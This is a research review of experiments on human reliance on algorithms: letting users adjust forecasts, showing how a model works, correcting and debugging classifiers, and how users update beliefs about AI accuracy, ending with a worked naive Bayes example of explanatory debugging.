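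| What people could do if they chose the model | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the forecasts were final | 32% |
| Move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount | 73% |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts more than doubled the share who chose to use it. It also reduced errors, because people who forecast alone did badly and fewer people now chose to do so. Dietvorst and colleagues found no sign that those who forecast alone were worse forecasters than those who used the model.

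Participants in the fourth group had no such choice. They saw every model forecast and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Their answers were 8 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with nearly 19 for people who forecast without seeing the model's answers. So just seeing the forecast moved people's answers towards it. Most users of decision support can already adjust forecasts in this way, so the large jump in uptake applies mainly where people would otherwise have to accept or reject the model's forecasts outright.

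The refusal may also have come partly from overconfidence rather than aversion to algorithms. Participants knew the model's average error but not their own, and someone who expected to be off by only 12 percentiles had a good reason to turn down a model that was off by 17.5. A supplementary experiment with 2,014 people also suggests that the refusal was not entirely specific to algorithms. Some participants could use an algorithm's forecasts, and others could use those of a previous participant. Letting them adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised uptake of the algorithm's from 46% to 69%, and of the person's from 21% to 41%. People seem to dislike being tied to a forecast that isn't their own, whether it comes from an algorithm or a person.

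### How little control is enough

The second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not adjust them, 47% chose the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, and these three shares were statistically indistinguishable.

Even perfect adjustments of up to 2 percentiles could reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles only to 15.5. Participants used less than the full allowance, moving forecasts by an average of 1.33 percentiles when the limit was 2 and 5 percentiles when it was 10. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but care little about how much. They can't rule out a small effect of the limit's size, and they didn't test limits below 2 or above 10.

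This is useful to anyone trying to promote a model, but it fits poorly with the idea that people want control so that they can fix the model's mistakes. A person who expected to catch serious errors should have found an adjustment limit of 2 percentiles almost useless. Being allowed to adjust the forecast seems instead to have made using the model feel acceptable.

The third experiment tested how people use a model after they have tried adjusting its forecasts. In a first round of ten forecasts, 818 participants either had to submit the model's forecasts unchanged, could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or could change them freely. They then learned how large their errors had been and picked a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust, 30% chose to rely entirely on the model in the second round, compared with 12% of the others. Participants who had been able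 to adjust were also more satisfied with their method and had a higher opinion of the model relative to themselves.

The adjusters may have thought better of the model for a reason other than control. People who had to submit the model's forecasts made none of their own, so they never found out how hard the task was. The adjusters did find out, and a disappointing first round alone could have raised their opinion of the model. Dietvorst and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote.

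An earlier working paper by the same three researchers, also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, further claimed that people who can adjust a model become more tolerant of its errors. After participants learned how they had done, satisfaction fell among those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, but not among those who could adjust them. However, participants had also read about two other methods before giving the second set of ratings, so either the results or the reading could have caused the change. The published version leaves out the claim about tolerance.

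### When adjustments cost more than they gain

Whether the right to adjust improves accuracy overall depends on two things that pull in opposite directions. More people use the model, which helps if it is better than they are, but they may also make its forecasts worse. The average reduction in error is

(p₁ − p₀) × (h − m) − p₁ × d

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of people who use the model without and with the right to adjust, h is the average error of people forecasting alone, m is the model's average error, and d is the average amount by which adjustments increase it.

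The third experiment gives rough values for the errors. In the second round, people who used the model unchanged were off by 18.20 percentiles, and people who forecast alone were off by 24.50. Those who adjusted freely were off by 20.25, so d is about 2. Those who adjusted by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.90, which is no reliable improvement on the model. At the second experiment's uptake rates of 47% and 71%, the extra uptake reduces error by 0.24 × 6.3, or about 1.5 percentiles. Free adjustment increases error by 0.71 × 2.05, also about 1.5, which cancels the gain. With the 10-percentile limit, nearly all of the gain remains.

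These numbers are only illustrative, because they combine two experiments and people chose their own methods in the second round. But in the first round, where methods were assigned randomly, people who could adjust freely did significantly worse than those who had to submit the model's forecasts. The group with limited adjustment fell in between.

The gain disappeared in an experiment reported in the working paper but not in the main text of the published version. In the experiment, 1,040 people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers and could use a model that was off by 4.3 ranks on average. The model was chosen by 47% of people when they could not change its forecasts, 75% when they could move each forecast by up to 5 ranks, and 77% when they could completely overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Yet the last group was no more accurate than the people who could change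 nothing. People in that group changed the ten forecasts open to them by 4.17 ranks on average, nearly as much as the model's own average error. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that limiting the size of each change is safer than limiting the number of changes.

If an organisation can require staff to use a model, p₀ is already 1, so letting them adjust its forecasts cannot increase uptake. Adjustments are then worthwhile only if they improve the forecasts.

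### A replication with bike rentals

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the first experiment with a different task and asked whether showing people how the model works would make it unnecessary to let them adjust its predictions. They recruited 300 people online and kept 280 after attention checks. Participants predicted how many bikes a city's residents would rent in a given hour from the temperature, humidity, wind speed, weather, time of day and type of day. The average was 190 bikes, and participants read that the model was off by about 80.

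The model was a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

predicted rentals = β₀ + f₁(temperature) + f₂(time of day) + … 

Here β₀ is a starting value, and each f turns one feature into a number of bikes to add or subtract. Because the contributions are separate, a chart can show each one. About half of the participants saw these charts before starting, and the rest saw nothing about how the model worked. In each group, some people could not change the forecasts, some could change them by up to 50 bikes, and some could change them freely.

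| Control over the forecasts | Chose the model | Mean error, charts shown | Mean error, no charts | Mean error, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 121.6 | 137.0 | 128.3 |
| Adjust by up to 50 | 73.9% | 105.8 | 113.4 | 109.5 |
| Change freely | No choice offered | 96.6 | 102.7 | 100.0 |

Adjustment had a clear effect on uptake (p = 0.003), but the charts had very little. Of the people who saw the charts, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who did not (p = 0.72). Errors were somewhat lower with charts in every row, but this could easily be chance, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect that small reliably. They suggest that people may have looked at the charts without working through them. The charts also describe the model's general behavior, such as predicting more rentals on warm days, and people can't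 tell from that whether its forecast for a particular day is too high.

Kate Kellogg of MIT Sloan and colleagues ran a workplace experiment with Tapestry, a fashion company whose product allocators decide how many items go to each store. According to MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?*, the allocators were less averse to recommendations from a model they could not interpret than to those from one they could. The experiment involved only one company, but together with the bike rental results it makes transparency look like a weak way to increase uptake.

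### Why this is uptake and not calibration

People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bikes had an average error of 109.5, compared with 128.3 for people who could not. By a rough calculation, the whole improvement came from more people using the model, and the adjustments probably made its forecasts slightly worse. If everyone who took the forecasts unchanged was off by the announced 80 bikes, the people who refused the model in the group that could not adjust must have been off by about 179. If those who refused it in the other group were just as bad, the rise in uptake alone would have lowered the average error to about 106. The actual average was 109.5, which implies that the adjustments added about 5 bikes of error to each forecast.

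The calculation assumes that the hours in the experiment were typical for the model and that the same sort of people refused it in both groups. Neither assumption is certain. But the group that could change the forecasts freely had no refusers to raise its average error, which was still 100. Copying the model would have reduced that error to about 80.

Bohlen and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that seeing the model's forecasts helped people find and correct its weaknesses. Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its forecasts. Some of this difference follows almost automatically from the study's design. Forty-seven participants had to submit the model's forecasts unchanged, so they could only tie with it, and others had to compete with a much more accurate model without seeing its forecasts. Among the 165 people who could both see and change the forecasts,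 which is the more useful group to consider, 67 (41%) beat the model.

Luck could produce a figure like that. A user could toss a coin for each of 20 forecasts to decide whether to move it up or down by five bikes. If the model is always off by more than five bikes, each adjustment is equally likely to help or hurt. Over the 20 forecasts, this user has a 41% chance of beating the model, a 41% chance of doing worse and an 18% chance of tying. The exact match is a coincidence, and real adjustments vary in size, so some of the 67 may well have adjusted with skill. One could test this by checking whether the same people beat the model again on new forecasts.

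The number of winners also doesn't show which forecasts people changed, and calibrated reliance depends on that. Reliance on a forecast is a matter of degree. If the model predicts 100 bikes and people rent 120, any answer between 100 and 140 is an improvement. An adjustment therefore helps if it is in the right direction and less than twice the model's error. A well-calibrated user leaves good forecasts mostly alone and makes large changes where the model is far off. Someone who chooses the model at the start and then changes every forecast by a few bikes counts as a success for uptake, even if the changes are unrelated to the model's errors.

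Some researchers add to the confusion by using "algorithm aversion" for responses to individual pieces of advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), in which people identified aeroplanes with advice that was sometimes wrong, applies the term to any rejection of correct advice. The rate of rejection was 45.1% in a sample of the general public and 44.4% in one from the US Military Academy at West Point. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. These people were already receiving advice and under-relied on it. The right to adjust the advice would not obviously reduce such under-reliance, and could even make it easier.

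### Whether people correct the largest errors

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people adjust the forecasts that most need it. They gave 292 people, most of them students in Zurich, the same task of predicting maths results. Participants chose between recommendations from a statistical model and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. The researchers had picked recommendations that differed by no more than 2 percentiles. One group had to submit the recommendation it received, while the other could change it without limit.

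When the recommendation was final, people chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised this share by 7 percentage points. Two features of the design may explain why people usually chose the model instead of showing algorithm aversion. The alternative was a stranger's forecast, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues had offered people their own. Sele and Chugunova chose a stranger's forecast because people tend to discount any advice in favour of what they already think. Participants also received no feedback during the task, so they could not see the model make mistakes.

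Letting people adjust the recommendation made the final forecasts slightly worse. The average error was 17.4 percentiles when people had to submit the recommendation and 18.0 when they could change it (p = 0.04), but average confidence in the submitted forecasts rose from 41 to 48 on a 100-point scale.

Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, but they changed the worst ones less often and by smaller amounts. Sele and Chugunova classed the worst quarter of recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles from the truth, as large errors. Participants changed 60% of these and 64% of the rest, and their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the large errors and 11.3 for the others. This pattern held whether the recommendations came from the model or from a person. Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail to act as an "emergency brake".

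That conclusion is fair for this set-up, but participants had only the same nine facts about each student as the model. When a student scores 30 percentiles above the forecast, those facts are misleading, and nothing on the screen shows this. Even an ideal user couldn't have identified most of these students, which is the objection to judging reliance by hindsight. If the model already makes good use of the nine facts, an ideal user would have changed almost nothing. The participants' mistake was to adjust the forecasts so often without any extra information.

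### Adjustments by people who know more

Professionals often have information that a model lacks. A planner may know that a shop is about to run a promotion, just as the emergency physicians in the bleeding study evidently knew things about their patients that the risk score left out. Dietvorst and colleagues cite 2009 research by Fildes and colleagues on experts in supply chain companies who adjusted statistical forecasts. The experts' large adjustments reduced error, but their small ones didn't help.

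This is nearly the opposite of the advice from the student forecasts. A tight limit keeps people with no extra information from making a model's forecasts much worse, but it would also stop the planner from doubling a forecast before a promotion, and it would still allow all the small, needless changes. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that a fixed number of unlimited changes may suit such experts better. The same arrangement failed in the airline experiment, but its participants were lay people working from the facts on the screen. The right limit depends on what the user knows, which the student, airline and bike experiments could not vary. Dietvorst and colleagues say that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

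One possible compromise is to let people make large changes but ask them to state what they know that the model doesn't. None of these experiments tried this. It would at least distinguish changes based on knowledge of a promotion from those based on a hunch, and the organisation could later check which kinds of reason had improved the forecasts.

### Control over how the model is built

All of these experiments give people outcome control, meaning they can modify or appeal a prediction after the model has made it. Process control means having a say in how the model is developed, for example by choosing which inputs it uses. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) tested both types of control with participants from the online platforms Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

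People were more willing to use the model when they could choose the algorithm used to train it, but not when they could change its inputs. Giving people control over both the process (how the model is built) and the outcome (the final forecast) worked no better than giving them one or the other. If the two kinds of control solved different problems, such as building a better model and fixing bad forecasts, then combining them ought to help at least somewhat more than either alone. The result fits better with the idea that people need some control but more of it adds little, which is also consistent with the finding that letting people adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles increases uptake as much as letting them adjust by up to 10.

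Most online participants also probably had no informed preference between training algorithms. Changing the inputs seems to make better use of what ordinary people know, since anyone can have a view on whether a student's favourite subject matters, yet that version failed. This suggests that people responded to making a choice rather than to improving the model, although the experiments measured willingness to use a model and can't establish why it changed.

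Cheng and Chouldechova also repeated an earlier outcome-control study and only partly confirmed its results. In an earlier workshop version, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), they discuss the difficulty of replicating this kind of research with crowdworkers. Bohlen and colleagues did find the effect in their preregistered bike-rental experiment, which they ran on Prolific. Letting people adjust a forecast therefore probably does increase uptake, but the size of the increase may depend heavily on who takes part. The jump from 32% to 76% in the first laboratory experiment is the largest of those described here.

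Process control is more useful to people who know the subject. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises earlier research in which users who could choose a forecasting model and its settings were more satisfied and made fewer adjustments afterwards. They didn't always choose the best model, but they often avoided the worst ones. If adjustments by poorly informed users tend to do harm, making fewer of them is a benefit. Choosing a model differs from responding to its mistakes, because the user chooses before knowing where it will go wrong.

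## Correcting and debugging a model's errors

Correcting a model's errors looks like a better way to learn where it fails than adjusting its forecasts. People have to find an error before they can correct it, but someone who lowers a forecast from 100 to 90 usually doesn't know whether it was wrong. The clearest finding from several experiments is that correcting a model can lower people's opinion of it. Much less is known about whether people who have corrected a model rely on it more sensibly, and the most direct test found no improvement. In all of these experiments the model ignored the corrections, although many participants had read that it was learning from them.

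### Correcting a face detector

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 online participants review boxes that they believed an AI system had drawn to mark faces in photographs. The researchers had actually drawn the boxes by hand. Participants went through three rounds of 30 photographs, with 18 mistakes in total, split about equally between boxes around things that were not faces and faces without a box.

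About half the participants corrected the system by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. They read that the system would update itself with their corrections between rounds, and a 45-second pause after each round made this more believable. The other participants only marked each result as right or wrong, and read that their answers would go to the researchers. Within each group, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

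Honeycutt and colleagues expected the effect of correcting a system's errors to depend on whether the system improved. Research on human teams had found that people trust a decision-maker more if the decision-maker takes their input into account, and less if it is ignored. But participants who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, whether or not it improved. Both differences were a little under half a standard deviation, by a rough conversion from the reported statistics.

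Participants noticed the changes in accuracy. Those who saw the system improve rated its progress higher than those who saw it stay the same or get worse, and they agreed more strongly than the constant-accuracy group that it had used their corrections properly. Yet their trust was not detectably higher. This may be reasonable, since everyone saw 18 mistakes in total, but a system that ends at 90% accuracy is more likely to be right about the next photograph than one that ends at 70%.

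### Why a corrected error may count for more

Both groups knew about most of the mistakes, because everyone had to judge every photograph and the researchers excluded the four people who failed to recognise at least three quarters of the mistakes or of the correct results. But the correcting group also had to fix each mistake by hand, while confirming a correct result took only a moment. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that this extra work made the mistakes more salient, so people remembered them better than the correct results and underestimated the system's accuracy.

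The researchers also suggest that people may have found the extra work annoying. They measured neither memory nor annoyance, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. It also can't separate the effect of correcting the system from the effect of believing that it was learning, because only the people who made corrections read that it was learning. Someone who expects a system to learn may judge its later mistakes more harshly.

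One response is to collect corrections without users noticing. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey of methods for fixing language models with human help, suggest inferring feedback from what users do, or asking for it without saying that it concerns the system they use. This might protect trust, but users would lose whatever they could learn about the model by correcting it. Lower trust is also only a problem if users trusted the model about the right amount to begin with.

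The face detector experiment doesn't show whether the lower opinion of the system did any harm. Participants could see for themselves whether a box contained a face, so they didn't need the system's help and made no decisions with it. The experiment measured beliefs and attitudes, which leaves open whether the people who made corrections would have rejected more good advice, more bad advice or both.

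### Three more experiments

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three further experiments by the same researchers. The first used the face detector again, now with a constant accuracy of 80%, and separated the two things that the 2020 experiment had combined. Some of the 107 participants gave binary feedback, marking each result as right or wrong, and others gave interactive feedback, correcting the boxes as well. Only some people in each group read that the system was updating.

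The other two experiments used text. A simple classifier labeled passages as coming from a history or a computer science textbook and highlighted the five words that most influenced each prediction. The researchers had deliberately altered it so that "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" counted as signs of history. Participants read three rounds of 15 passages, and the classifier labeled 80% of them correctly in every round. One group thought it was doing quality control, a second corrected the classifier's choice of subject, and a third also changed its list of important words. The second and third groups read that the classifier was updating, but it was not.

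| | Faces | Text, fixed order | Text, varied order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 university students |
| Effect of feedback type on perceived accuracy | p = 0.050, reported as not significant | p = 0.389 | p = 0.422 |
| Effect of feedback type on trust | Not significant | p = 0.431 | p = 0.226 |
| Perceived accuracy between first and last rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |
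| Actual accuracy | 80% throughout | 80% throughout | 80% throughout |

The paper's abstract is more definite than these results. It states that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy where there was an objectively correct answer, whether or not the system improved. That describes the 2020 experiment, but the new face experiment did not vary whether the system improved. The effect of giving feedback on perceived accuracy in the face experiment was borderline, and the reported test statistic, F(1, 103) = 3.71, actually corresponds to a p-value of about 0.057. The effect on trust was not significant either.

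The type of feedback had a significant effect on only one measure, a rating of how the system had changed over the three rounds. People who corrected boxes rated the change more negatively than people who gave binary feedback, with a p-value just under 0.05. This is weak evidence because, with two factors tested on three measures, there would be roughly a one in four chance of at least one such result even if neither factor had any effect. In the 2020 experiment, correcting had affected the other two measures but not this one.

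Still, the new experiment doesn't contradict the old one. The difference in perceived accuracy was about 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 in 2020, and a smaller sample made it harder to detect. The results agree partly because two of the four groups in the new experiment consist of data from 2020. Correcting errors probably lowers people's estimates of a model's accuracy somewhat, but the evidence that it lowers trust comes from a single experiment.

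Reading that the system was updating made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that people judged a learning system more harshly. But this was not a strong test, because many of those who had read about the updates may have doubted that the system was learning. When asked whether it used their feedback correctly, they gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7, only slightly above neutral.

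### Objective and subjective feedback

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference between faces and text to how subjective the feedback is. A region of a photograph either contains a face or doesn't, so drawing a missing box corrects an obvious mistake. Choosing the five words that best identify a history passage takes some judgement, and people who change the list may feel that they are shaping the system to work as they would. Earlier studies in which people liked having control mostly concerned preferences. For example, people who could adjust the weights in a citation recommender found the same recommendations more relevant.

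The idea is plausible, but these experiments give it little support. Feedback type had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or trust in any of the three, so those measures show no clear contrast to explain. It did affect one measure, the rating of change, but the reported results for text do not include that rating. Honeycutt and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly, and that the text classifier gave explanations while the face detector did not.

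Another difference between the tasks could produce the same pattern even if opinion played no part. People did extra work only on the system's mistakes in the face task, but in the text task they could also revise the word lists of passages that the classifier had got right. If effort makes a case memorable, the text task would have reinforced people's memory of correct answers as well as wrong ones. An experiment could test this by requiring an equally laborious action, such as redrawing a box, when the face detector was right.

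The perceived improvement in the text classifier is a firmer result, but giving feedback can't explain it. People in every group thought the classifier had become more accurate, including those who had no reason to think it was updating. The order of the passages may have contributed. The round accounted for about 17% of the variation in perceived accuracy when everyone saw the same order, but under 5% when the order varied, although the two experiments also had different participants. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people came to accept the classifier's reasoning as they saw more of its highlighted words.

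Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite a similar 2020 finding that some participants expected a model to improve after their session whether or not they had given it feedback. These results are a reason for caution when evaluating interactive systems, because users who report that a system improved after they corrected it may well say the same of one that never changed.

In all of these experiments, participants had to give feedback on every case. Users of most real systems can choose whether to correct an error, which may make correction less annoying or lead them to correct only the errors that matter to them.

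### Which cases people see

People's opinion of a model may depend as much on which cases they correct as on the work of correcting them. In active learning, uncertainty sampling shows users only the cases on which the model is least confident. The model makes more mistakes on these cases than it normally does, so they are a poor sample for judging its accuracy.

For *In Automation We Trust* (2020), Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues taught 605 online participants to distinguish two similar dog breeds and then had them "train" a simulated classifier by confirming or changing its labels on 25 images. After a ten-second pause for a supposed update, participants saw 25 new images with the classifier's labels and could again accept or change each label. The second set came from the same mixture of easy and hard images for everyone, and the training had no effect on the classifier's labels.

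In a study by Iuzzolino and colleagues, people who had trained the classifier only on low-confidence images later changed 22% of its labels, compared with 17% for those who had seen a random mixture and 11% for those who had seen only high-confidence images. Trust was correspondingly lower after low-confidence training (an average of 3.98 on a seven-point scale) than after high-confidence training (4.87). The study also compared seven ways of showing or hiding the classifier's confidence during training, but these mattered much less than the choice of images.

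Unlike the face detector studies, this one recorded what people did with the classifier's answers. Iuzzolino and colleagues treat the low-confidence group's behaviour as a loss of trust that designers should avoid. But the classifier was wrong on roughly a fifth of the images, judging by the error rates the researchers built into it. The more suspicious group therefore changed about as many labels as were wrong, while the more trusting group changed about half as many, so it would be misleading to take the higher trust score as the better result. The suspicious group wasn't necessarily better calibrated, because the paper reports how many labels people changed but not whether those labels were the incorrect ones.

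### Debugging a model before using it

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, directly tested whether finding a model's errors teaches people when to rely on it. In a training exercise similar to software debugging, people looked for errors in a model's advice and explanations before they went on using it. The exercise didn't alter the model, so any benefit had to come from what people learned.

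The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using the same two-step procedure as Schemmer and colleagues' experiment. The model's answer came with ten words highlighted. Participants judged ten reviews before the exercise and ten after it. The model was right about eight in each set, but participants did not know this. They earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

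The exercise consisted of eight other reviews. In three of the four groups, people adjusted any highlights that seemed wrong and said whether the model's answer was right. They then learned whether it was and which wrong highlights they had missed. One group debugged the reviews in random order, another began with the model's best performances, and the third with its worst. The control group judged the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks and received no feedback.

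| | All debugging groups, before | All debugging groups, after | Worst-first group, before | Worst-first group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| Switched to the model's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% | 39% | 29% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

After the debugging exercise, people followed less of the model's right advice and were no better at resisting its wrong advice. Before the exercise, they switched to the model's answer in 38% of the cases where it would have corrected them and 36% of the cases where it would have misled them, so they could hardly tell right advice from wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 30% and 39%. The figures for wrong advice are unreliable because each set of ten reviews contained only two wrong answers from the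 model, but they show no improvement.

The fall in accuracy was statistically significant. The fall in RAIR was significant in the worst-first group, but narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold across the debugging groups as a whole. He et al. conclude that seeing a model's weaknesses early may put people off using it.

This conclusion is doubtful because changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the four groups, including the control group, which did no debugging. People may have been getting tired, since the session took 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30. There is also little evidence that order mattered. He and colleagues point out that 14 people in the best-first group reached at least 80% accuracy in the second set, compared with nine in each of the other debugging groups. But 11 people in the control group also reached that level, and each group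 had about 60 members. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that this exercise helps, but much weaker evidence that it does harm.

The choice of reviews may have limited what people could learn. He and colleagues chose the debugging reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them, compared with a fifth of the other reviews, to show both its strengths and its weaknesses. They also selected reviews based on whether the explanations were informative, not whether they illustrated a recurring kind of mistake. Eight such examples could teach people that the model made mistakes, but probably not how to recognise new ones.

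### When feedback doesn't change reliance

For correction to improve reliance, an error has to change what the user believes about the model, and that belief has to change what the user does. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked users' beliefs from one case to the next, and its data show how often errors fail to change them. In the experiment, 240 people used a simulated AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images, with ten trials of each. On every trial, participants decided whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was right, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. They could not correct the AI, so the experiment concerns how people respond to evidence of errors, whether or not they have to fix them.

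The researchers compared these ratings with those of an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

new belief = (S × p₀ + c) ÷ (S + c + f)

Here p₀ is the user's initial belief that the AI will be right, S is the number of past cases that belief counts as, and c and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers seen since. Suppose a user starts at 60% with S = 10. If the next answer is wrong, the belief should fall to 6 ÷ 11, or about 55%, and if it is right, the belief should rise to 7 ÷ 11, or about 64%.

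On average, participants changed their ratings in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a second analysis of the same data, found that this average combines two very different responses. Participants did not change their rating at all on 67.3% of trials, but when they did, they moved it about 95% as far as the formula required. They were more likely to change it when the AI's performance was further from what they had expected.

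The second figure leaves out all the unchanged ratings, which is bound to make the average response look stronger. An unchanged rating may also hide a small change of mind. After nine trials, the user in the example might be at 70%, with a belief now worth 19 cases. The next right answer should raise the rating by only 1.5 points and a wrong one should lower it by 3.5, and many people wouldn't bother to move a slider for so small a change. But small changes of mind can't explain all the unchanged ratings. Some participants never changed their rating during any task, so they started and ended each task an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy. The other participants reduced their error from 30.5 points to 21.1.

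Biswas and colleagues distinguish three failures that can look alike if researchers measure only whether reliance improves: the user's belief may not change, may change too little, or may change without affecting what the user does. These failures call for different remedies. If beliefs don't change, showing people more errors of the same kind may achieve nothing, and Biswas and colleagues suggest trying prompts to reflect or running summaries of performance. If beliefs change but behaviour doesn't, people may need help applying their beliefs to the decision. This last failure does not seem to have been the main problem in their experiment, where people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy strongly predicted whether they used its answers.

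The participants in He and colleagues' study come closest to the first failure. On average, they estimated that the model had been right on about 6.0 of ten reviews before debugging and about 5.9 afterwards, when the true figure was eight both times. An ideal learner who started at 60%, gave that belief the weight of ten cases, and then saw the model get four reviews right and four wrong would have ended at 10 ÷ 18, or 56%, which is further from the truth than the participants' estimate. Eight reviews with the model's normal error rate would have raised the learner's estimate to about 69%. Debugging examples therefore need to reflect how often the model is wrong in normal use, or users need to know that the sample is unusual.

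In the face detector experiment of 2020, the problem may instead have been that people changed their beliefs in the wrong direction. Everyone saw 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so both groups saw the same evidence about overall accuracy, but those who made corrections may have given too much weight to the mistakes. A running count of right and wrong answers might help with this as well as with beliefs that don't change, but none of these experiments tried one.

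Even with an accurate count, users would form only a belief about the model as a whole, and they may carry that belief into tasks where it doesn't apply. Biswas and colleagues found that people who finished one task with a 10-point higher opinion of the AI began the next with one that was 3 to 4 points higher, although its accuracy differed from task to task. Even within a single task, knowing that a model is right 80% of the time helps a user decide how often to follow it, but not when. Guo and colleagues found in their reanalysis of the law-school questions that deciding when to follow the model was the users' main difficulty.

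To know when to follow a model, a user has to learn what kinds of cases it gets wrong. The sabotaged text classifier would have been a good test of this, because it had a weakness people could discover: it treated "hardware" as a sign of history. Honeycutt and colleagues asked participants how accurate the classifier was, but not which passages it would get wrong next.

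## Telling the model why it was wrong

Correcting a label gives the model the right answer but not the cause of its error. A model can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a user who checks only the answers will miss this. Researchers have built ways for users to correct a model's reasons, and these do change what the model depends on. Their effect on users is much less clear. Most experiments measured trust, frustration or workload. In one that also recorded behaviour, explanations made less knowledgeable people more likely to accept wrong predictions.

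### Right answers for bad reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built an example from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They added a small grey square to a corner of every picture. In the training pictures the shade of the square indicated the digit, while in the test pictures it was random. A neural network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. The same network scored 96% on test pictures without the squares. Every training label was correct, so relabelling would not have helped.

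They also describe a real model that predicted which pneumonia patients would have to return to hospital. It treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, although pneumonia patients with asthma are in more danger. These patients had done well because hospitals gave them better care. Here too the labels were accurate, so a doctor checking them would have found no mistake.

### Changing the weight of a word

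When a user corrects a wrong label, the model still has to infer why it was wrong. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an engineer who moves her colleague Bob's message about hockey into her sports folder. She has to hope the program learns from the topic and not the sender.

In their alternative, explanatory debugging, the program shows the reasons for each prediction and the user corrects those reasons directly. They built it into EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders. EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as separate evidence and multiplies the evidence together:

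score of folder c = P(c) × P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c) × …

P(c) is the share of training messages in folder c, and P(w | c) is the probability of word w in that folder. The folder with the higher score wins. The classifier estimates each word's probability as

P(w | c) = (p + F) ÷ (the sum of p + F over all listed words)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. The other number, p, is a count of pretend occurrences. It is normally 1, so that a word the folder has never contained doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. EluciDebug lets users change p for each word and folder by dragging a bar up or down. They can also add words to the list or remove them.

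Suppose the list has four words, and the hockey and baseball folders each hold five messages with 16 occurrences of those words in total. Adding one pretend occurrence of each word makes 20 per folder. "Bob" occurs seven times in hockey and once in baseball, so its probabilities are 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40 and 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10. "Pitcher" never occurs in hockey and occurs twice in baseball, so its probabilities are 0.05 and 0.15. Bob now sends a message that mentions a pitcher. Hockey scores 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.010 and baseball scores 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.0075, so the classifier wrongly picks hockey.

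The user could move the message to the baseball folder, which adds one occurrence of each of the message's words there and makes the folder larger. Or the user could raise the baseball value of p for "Bob" from 1 to 11, which makes the word's probability in baseball 12 ÷ 30 = 0.40, the same as in hockey.

| | Probability of "Bob" in hockey and in baseball | Prediction for this message | Prediction for a message with only "Bob" |
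|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 and 0.10 | Hockey, 57% | Hockey, 80% |
| After correcting the label | 0.40 and 0.14 | Baseball, 60% | Hockey, 71% |
| After changing the weight | 0.40 and 0.40 | Baseball, 67% | Neither, 50% |

Correcting the label fixes this message, but Bob's name still counts strongly towards hockey. Changing the weight removes his name's influence on the prediction. More labels would do the same only if Bob wrote about baseball often enough. EluciDebug also rescales p as the user labels more messages, because the growing values of F would otherwise outweigh the change.

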